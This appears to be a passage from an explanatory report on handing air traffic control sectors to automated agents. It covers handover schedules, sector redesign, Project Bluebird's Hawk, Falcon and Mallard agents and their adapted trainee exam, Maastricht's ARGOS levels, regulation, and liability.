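Suppose the agent is due to take over at 23:00. At 22:15, the supervisor checks that the forecast stays within the agent's approved limits. At 22:40, the agent starts planning for every flight in the sector or about to enter it, but issues no clearances. (Mallard's plans include arrivals expected within 15 minutes.) The controller reviews the plans and enters anything the computer lacks, such as a climb promised to a crew or an agreement made by telephone. At 23:00, the controller stops issuing clearances and the agent starts. The screens in neighbouring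 sectors show the change, and the controller stays for another ten minutes in case something is wrong.

The agent could instead take only new arrivals while the controller kept the flights already inside. This would avoid transferring all the traffic at once, but the sector would be under mixed allocation until the controller's last flight had left. In the square sector described earlier, about three of the original 12 flights would still be there after ten minutes.

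Switching back in the morning is harder, because a person needs time to learn the traffic. The 2019 slides list questions that ARGOS must be able to answer, and several would make a good briefing. A controller could ask why a flight is on a heading instead of going directly to its exit, why it has not started climbing, what climb rate the plan assumes, and in what order flights will reach the exit point. The controller should be able to ask these questions while the agent is still in charge, so the centre has to start the switch before the morning traffic builds up.

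With a single traffic limit, control of a sector could switch between the agent and the human controller too often. If the limit is 12 flights and the forecast alternates between 11 and 13 every half hour, control would switch every half hour. Two limits would prevent this. The agent could take over only when the forecast is below nine for the next two hours, and hand back control when it exceeds 12. Planners of ordinary sectors also try to avoid frequent changes. *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes a program that accepts only plans without overloaded sectors and tries to minimise the number of sector changes.

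Automating the decision to switch would be riskier. De Rooij writes that nobody has found a reliable way for an air traffic control system to decide when to change its own level of automation. In a study by Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019), a system used controllers' brain activity and eye movements to choose between two levels every five minutes. Performance and satisfaction improved, but the level was often too high or too low because the system had no intermediate option. A sector that is either automated or human-controlled has the same limitation, so it may be better to start with a supervisor who switches sectors according to a timetable.

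### Redrawing the boundaries

A centre could also change the sector to suit the agent. *GraphDAC* (2023) distinguishes between drawing new boundaries each time and recombining fixed blocks of airspace. In one design that recombines blocks, the busiest blocks stay at the centre of each sector and only the others move between sectors. Fixed blocks would probably suit an automated sector better, because engineers could test the agent on every permitted combination in advance.

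Larger sectors need fewer handovers. If the agent controlled both of the square sectors, the 34 flights an hour that cross their shared boundary would no longer need one. The agent might have little trouble monitoring the larger area, but neighbouring sectors would have to absorb more traffic if it failed.

Dhodapkar, Smidt and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control*, trained a program to choose among 25 rectangular grids for dividing a 100-by-100-mile area. In 91% of test cases, it picked the grid that an exhaustive search found to be best. The number of aircraft influenced its choice most.

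They also simulated aircraft that negotiate their own entry into each sector, without controllers. With 60 aircraft around New York's Kennedy airport, the computing time for coordination between sectors rose from 32 seconds on a two-by-two grid to 67 seconds on a six-by-six grid. The coarsest grid had the fewest near-collisions there, because most converging arrivals stayed in one sector, but it had the most when the traffic was artificial. A later passage in the paper contradicts the Kennedy result, so that result is weak evidence for large sectors, although it fits the expectation that a boundary through converging traffic causes trouble.

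Real boundaries change far more slowly. Maastricht and the neighbouring Reims centre spent several years redesigning their shared airspace so that the boundary follows traffic flows instead of national borders, according to International Airport Review's *EUROCONTROL's MUAC and Reims ACC redesign airspace boundary to improve traffic flow*. ATC Network's *Optimising airspace above the Netherlands and north-west Germany* describes another redesign that took several years and introduced a pair of routes that separate opposite flows. Similar changes could prepare a sector for automation by moving busy crossings away from its edges. Changing boundaries from hour to hour would be harder, partly because controllers are trained and licensed for particular airspace.

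### Should the situation decide instead?

Changing the allocation by the hour partly addresses the objection, raised by some controllers in the first Delft experiment, that delegation should depend on the situation. But it still treats every flight in the sector alike. Controllers in that experiment often delegated a flight once it had finished its climb or was clear of a conflict. De Rooij suggests that a system could likewise reassign flights as their complexity changes, which a timetable for a whole sector cannot do. However, control would change hands much more often, and somebody could lose track of a flight each time.

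The objection matters most where the situation changes quickly. Henderson, De Ath and Pepper note that a delay of only a few minutes can create a conflict. In a sector like London Middle, an allocation chosen an hour ahead could soon be wrong for several flights. In a high sector at night, traffic may stay easy for hours, and a controller deciding flight by flight might well give the agent every flight anyway.

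## Can an automated agent run a sector yet, and do the rules allow it?

No automated agent appears to have controlled a sector of live traffic by the start of December 2026. The agents with the most detailed published test results come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The best of them, Hawk, passed three of the four parts of an exam adapted from the early training of British controllers, but failed the part on safety. Licensing rules are written for human controllers, and regulators have not decided how they would approve an agent that works unsupervised.

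### A trainee's exam, adapted for machines

New recruits at NATS begin with a five-month course called Area Basic. They take classroom lessons and work through about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector, Medway, while someone plays the pilots and answers by voice. Instructors grade six areas: safety, controlling (getting aircraft where they need to go), planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors such as how well a trainee recovers from mistakes.

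The Bluebird team spent a year in workshops with controllers and instructors, turning this course into "Machine Basic Training". According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, agents can practise on copies of the training exercises any number of times, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. Each agent sits three half-hour exam exercises. An instructor watches, marks each area on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the marks. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and judges each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

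The exam leaves out communication, because the agents don't speak, and human factors, because the team has not yet worked out what they would mean for a machine.

To check how much the marks depended on the examiner, the team asked at least seven instructors to mark each of 19 recorded runs, in which either a trainee or an agent controlled the traffic. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and they were as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees. That is enough agreement to trust a clear pattern, though two instructors could easily give the same run different marks.

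### How Hawk and Falcon did

Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers, instructors' comments and training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. If two aircraft have to swap levels, for example, Hawk can turn both so that they pass at a safe distance while one climbs and the other descends. It does not plan beyond its next clearance.

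Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points, each with a level. It generates variations on these paths, favours the ones that are safer and more efficient, and repeats the process. It searches only for plans that meet the agreed exit conditions.

| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
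| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon lost marks on controlling because it tended to use highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques that trainees learn. Hawk improved after its developers changed it to look for conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

Both agents failed on safety even though the assessors' comments record no losses of separation. NATS expects a clearance to stay safe if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly, but the agents sometimes relied on everything going as predicted. The comments on Hawk list six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk corrected by giving new headings.

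The stricter standard makes sense, because ninety minutes without a loss of separation is very little evidence of safety. If losses occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 1.5 hours is e^(−1.5λ). Even an agent that averaged two losses an hour would have a 5% chance of completing the exam without one. To show with 95% confidence that losses occur less than once in 100,000 hours (an invented target), an agent would need about 300,000 hours without a loss, or 34 years of continuous work in one sector.

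Simulation could provide those hours much faster, but the simulated aircraft would have to behave like real ones. In the exam exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft in Bluebird's simulator stayed, on average, within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of the paths they had flown in the training college's simulator. That comparison was between two simulators, so it does not show how closely either matches real flights.

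*Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic service providers, gives one reason for the first failures. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, says the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning. He considers the agent's design sound and blames a lack of processing power. He does not name the agent, but the description fits Falcon. There seems to be no published retest of Falcon that would confirm his explanation.

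More recent observations suggest that Hawk can also be too cautious. In the sessions that Procter and colleagues describe, it treated one aircraft as a risk to another because it was catching up at 12 knots, which is only a mile every five minutes. Hawk also kept a flight on an assigned heading when the controllers would have let it resume its own route, and they could not work out why. Falcon displays its complete plans, but one controller said they were "a lot to interpret".

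The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* calls for AI that operators can interpret. When an agent runs a sector, controllers in adjacent sectors may have the greatest need to understand it, because they have to anticipate what the agent will do with a flight before it reaches them.

### Simulating a plan before using it

Mallard, the newer agent designed for airspace with parallel lanes, addresses the weakness that kept Hawk from passing. It starts with the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour, then repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilots, and a 15-minute loss of communication in which aircraft keep following their last clearances.

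When two aircraft come too close in one of these simulations, Mallard tries a solution from a ranked list based on controllers' methods, such as climbing one aircraft and descending the other. It then simulates the whole airspace again, because the change may have created a new conflict with a third aircraft. If so, it tries to resolve that one too, or goes back and tries another solution. It issues clearances only once it has a plan that keeps every aircraft separated. It repeats this cycle every few seconds.

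The check for lost communication could also give people about 15 minutes to take over if Mallard itself failed, provided no unexpected traffic arrived from neighbouring sectors.

Kent and colleagues have discussed Mallard's reasoning with British controllers, who found it similar to their own, but no exam grades for Mallard seem to have been published yet. Machine Basic Training is open to any agent that can operate through the simulator's software, so it could also test agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates such agents for the same job.

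### Working beside people

Hawk's satisfactory grade for coordination means that its aircraft left the sector at the agreed levels. But in the exam those levels are fixed in advance, and the next sector is assumed to know about any heading an aircraft is on when it leaves. In real operations, the next sector's controller could refuse the flight, ask for another level or find that the heading takes the aircraft towards other traffic. An agent could pass the exam without handling any of these situations.

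The grades also don't show how neighbouring controllers would behave. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers. Controllers who knew a colleague's style well relied more on unspoken agreements about handovers and on shortcuts that save time and fuel. Controllers were more cautious with unfamiliar or inexperienced colleagues and made their intentions more explicit. They adjusted their trust continually as they worked together.

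Controllers would probably treat an automated sector like an unfamiliar colleague at first, so flights might lose some of those shortcuts at its boundary. Controllers could come to trust a predictable agent more over time, but a software update could suddenly change its behavior, and everyone working next to it would have to learn that behavior again.

The closest known trial of this arrangement took place in Bluebird's simulation of British airspace. In the magazine Aerospace America, Karp and Iannotta describe how an agent controlled recorded traffic in London Middle while human controllers did the same in London Upper, the sector directly above. The controllers commented on the agent's performance afterwards.

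The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising", but Karp and Iannotta give no figures for handovers, workload or conflicts at the boundary. They also don't say whether the human controllers then had to handle the flights that the agent sent upwards, or whether each side worked from its own copy of the recorded traffic. Only the first arrangement would test sector allocation.

### Did the live trials take place?

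Bluebird's main goal for 2026 was a "shadow trial", in which an agent receives live information about real flights but sends instructions only to simulated copies of them. Researchers would then compare its decisions with those of the controllers at Swanwick, the centre responsible for most of the airspace over England and Wales. Data would flow only out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect real traffic.

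NATS expected the equipment to be ready by Easter 2025. But in early 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Bluebird's simulation, described the live data link as still in development. It listed the shadow trial as a future aim, along with trials of several agents in several real sectors. There seems to be no published report of either.

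A successful shadow trial would show that an agent can cope with an ordinary day's traffic and weather, but it would be a poor test of handovers to people. Suppose the agent climbs a simulated flight earlier than the controller climbs the real one, so that the simulated one leaves the sector 2,000 feet higher. The controller in the next sector sees and handles only the real aircraft. Trials with several agents would test handovers only between agents. To learn how people cope with handovers from agents, researchers would need to repeat something like the London Middle trial, make sure that flights pass between agents and controllers, and measure what happens at the boundary.

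### Maastricht's ARGOS

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes ARGOS as the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions, although it is still a prototype. According to Hendrickx, its plans must keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The margin grows because predictions are less certain further ahead. ARGOS also tries to send flights directly to their exit points, climb them early, descend them late and sequence them at the exit. Its solutions must be stable, which would matter to a neighbouring controller because each change of plan could alter how a flight arrives.

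De Rooij sets out how the work would be divided at each level.

| ARGOS level | What the automation does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls no flights | Controls every flight |
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and carries out approved plans by data link | Approves, rejects or asks to revise each plan, and instructs aircraft without data link |
| 2 | Controls the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Controls the rest and can take flights back |
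| 3 | Controls every flight and raises an alert when one is outside its limits | Monitors when asked, or takes back the flights concerned |

Level 2 is therefore a form of mixed allocation. Level 3 gives the automation every flight and is the highest level that Maastricht plans to use. Maastricht's Level 3 is closer to Level 4 of the European Master Plan than to that plan's Level 3, because the controller only needs to supervise on request.

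If the controller takes back a flight at Level 3, the sector returns to Level 2. An ARGOS sector would therefore change from fully automated to mixed as soon as traffic became difficult. The controller would then have to work around automated flights that he or she had not been following, when traffic was most demanding. Maastricht would need to test this transition as well as each level on its own.

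The centre plans to introduce Level 1 gradually, to check the system and let controllers get used to it. Some parts are already in use. Since 2020, the menus that controllers use to enter clearances have shown occupied levels in colour. In 2024, Maastricht added a display of combinations of level and heading that are conflict-free for the next eight minutes. The controller still makes the decision in both cases. ARGOS was still in development in 2025, and there seems to be no later report of Level 2 or 3 being used in live traffic.

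### Who may control a sector?

British controllers must train and qualify for each sector before they can work it alone. Procter and Rouncefield note that they must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep a qualification. Regulation 2015/340 sets the requirements for their training. Britain inherited the regulation from the EU, which licenses its controllers under the same rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs the en-route controllers and also regulates air traffic control.

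Software cannot hold a controller's licence, even if it passes Machine Basic Training. A centre would more plausibly ask its regulator to approve the agent as equipment, with a licensed controller still in charge of the sector. Existing rules might allow this if the controller supervised the agent, but a sector with no person in charge would probably require new rules.

Keane and colleagues report that the FAA, the UK Civil Aviation Authority and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have issued draft guidance on AI. The guidance goes beyond ordinary software testing to cover issues such as transparency and whether an organisation is ready to use the system.

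EASA defines three levels of AI. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI works in a team with them, and Level 3 AI acts partly or entirely without supervision. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3. The EASA guidance they use covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, so it would not cover an agent running a sector unsupervised.

How much this matters depends partly on how the agent works. Hawk makes decisions using rules that people wrote, so guidance on machine learning may be less relevant to it than the usual requirements for safety-critical software. Maastricht planned to certify ARGOS through the existing process. Hendrickx's slides mention machine learning for predicting climb rates and speeds from data such as aircraft type and temperature.

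Whatever the process, the centre would probably have to present an assurance case, a structured argument that supports a main claim with smaller claims and evidence. The UK regulator already recommends assurance cases for safety. For an automated sector, the main claim might be that the agent keeps traffic acceptably safe. Smaller claims could cover conflicts inside the sector, handovers, and what happens when the agent fails. The exam provides some evidence about conflicts inside the sector, but almost none about handovers or agent failure.

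Bluebird's own assurance case has the more modest aim of showing that its simulation is accurate enough for its intended uses. Keane and colleagues have set out the evidence they need but do not yet claim to have shown that the simulation is accurate enough. A safety argument for an agent would depend on this assurance case for any evidence that came from the simulator.

The American project closest to operation seems to be more limited. TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive* reported in September 2026 that the FAA aimed to launch an AI-based tool in Washington, DC, the following week. According to the headline, the tool was meant to assist air traffic control, not take over a sector.

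### Who would answer for a collision?

Maastricht had outside help with a legal study of ARGOS. According to Hendrickx's summary, automation shifts liability from operators to organisations and producers, and its basis from negligence to defectiveness. After a collision in an automated sector, a court would be more likely to ask whether the software was defective, or whether the centre should have been using it, than whether a controller had been careless, as it might ask today.

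Two aircraft could collide in an automated sector because the agent had the wrong weight for one of them and misjudged its climb, without any controller having made a careless decision. The developer could blame the data, the data supplier could blame the airline, and both could argue that the centre should have had an independent check. A contract could settle in advance how these organisations share the cost, but not whether any of them had broken the law.

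It would be harder to assign responsibility for a collision at the sector boundary. The agent might offer a flight on terms that its own prediction should have ruled out, and the human controller might accept it and then turn it towards another aircraft. Investigators would need an exact record of who controlled each flight, what information each side had and when any release took effect. Controllers also need to know before starting work whether accepting a flight from an agent means accepting responsibility for the agent's plan.

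The law on automated control is still developing. Keane and colleagues note that the UK Law Commission was examining the legal framework for autonomous flight, particularly liability. Its conclusions may not apply directly to a ground system that instructs aircraft with human crews, because a court could also examine the actions of a pilot who followed a bad clearance.

### What providers and controllers want

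NATS gives two aims for Bluebird on different pages. One is to achieve a world first, an AI system that works with controllers and runs part of the airspace during live trials. The other is to develop agents that would "help and potentially advise air traffic controllers". The aims are compatible because a team can build an independent agent to find out what is possible, then use it as an adviser. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that this was the plan, because an autonomous controller would "rightly take a very long time to regulate".

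Marc Thomas of NATS nevertheless wants regulators to start considering higher levels of automation now, and doubts they will unless somebody pushes for it. So far, Bluebird's research has instead reached regular work at NATS through the selection of trainee controllers. In autumn 2025, NATS assessed applicants for controller training on a platform based on Bluebird's simulation (NATS, 2026).

Procter and Rouncefield, who are also part of Bluebird, describe two ways of using an agent, both of which keep a person in the sector. A controller could supervise an agent that runs the sector, or run the sector with an agent's recommendations. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work to protect a supervising controller's skills.

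Maastricht is more willing to let the computer control traffic by itself, but presents this as a way to "leave the routine work to the machine". In his slides, Hendrickx tells controllers that automation is not a threat and that they have been involved from the start. De Rooij, whose research was linked to ARGOS, does not expect agents to have full authority over flights soon, but thinks some flights could be highly automated within the coming decade or decades. Similar forecasts have been wrong before, including Hunt and Zellweger's 1987 prediction that the FAA's new computers would lead to highly automated control by the turn of the century.

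Controllers' associations do not seem to have published a position on fully automated sectors. IFATCA, their international federation, reports that it is coordinating work by staff organisations on a common position for the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The same report mentions controllers' worries about liability when jamming or false signals disrupt satellite navigation. An automated agent in a neighbouring sector would raise a similar worry, since controllers could again be held responsible for the effects of a technical fault they could not have prevented.
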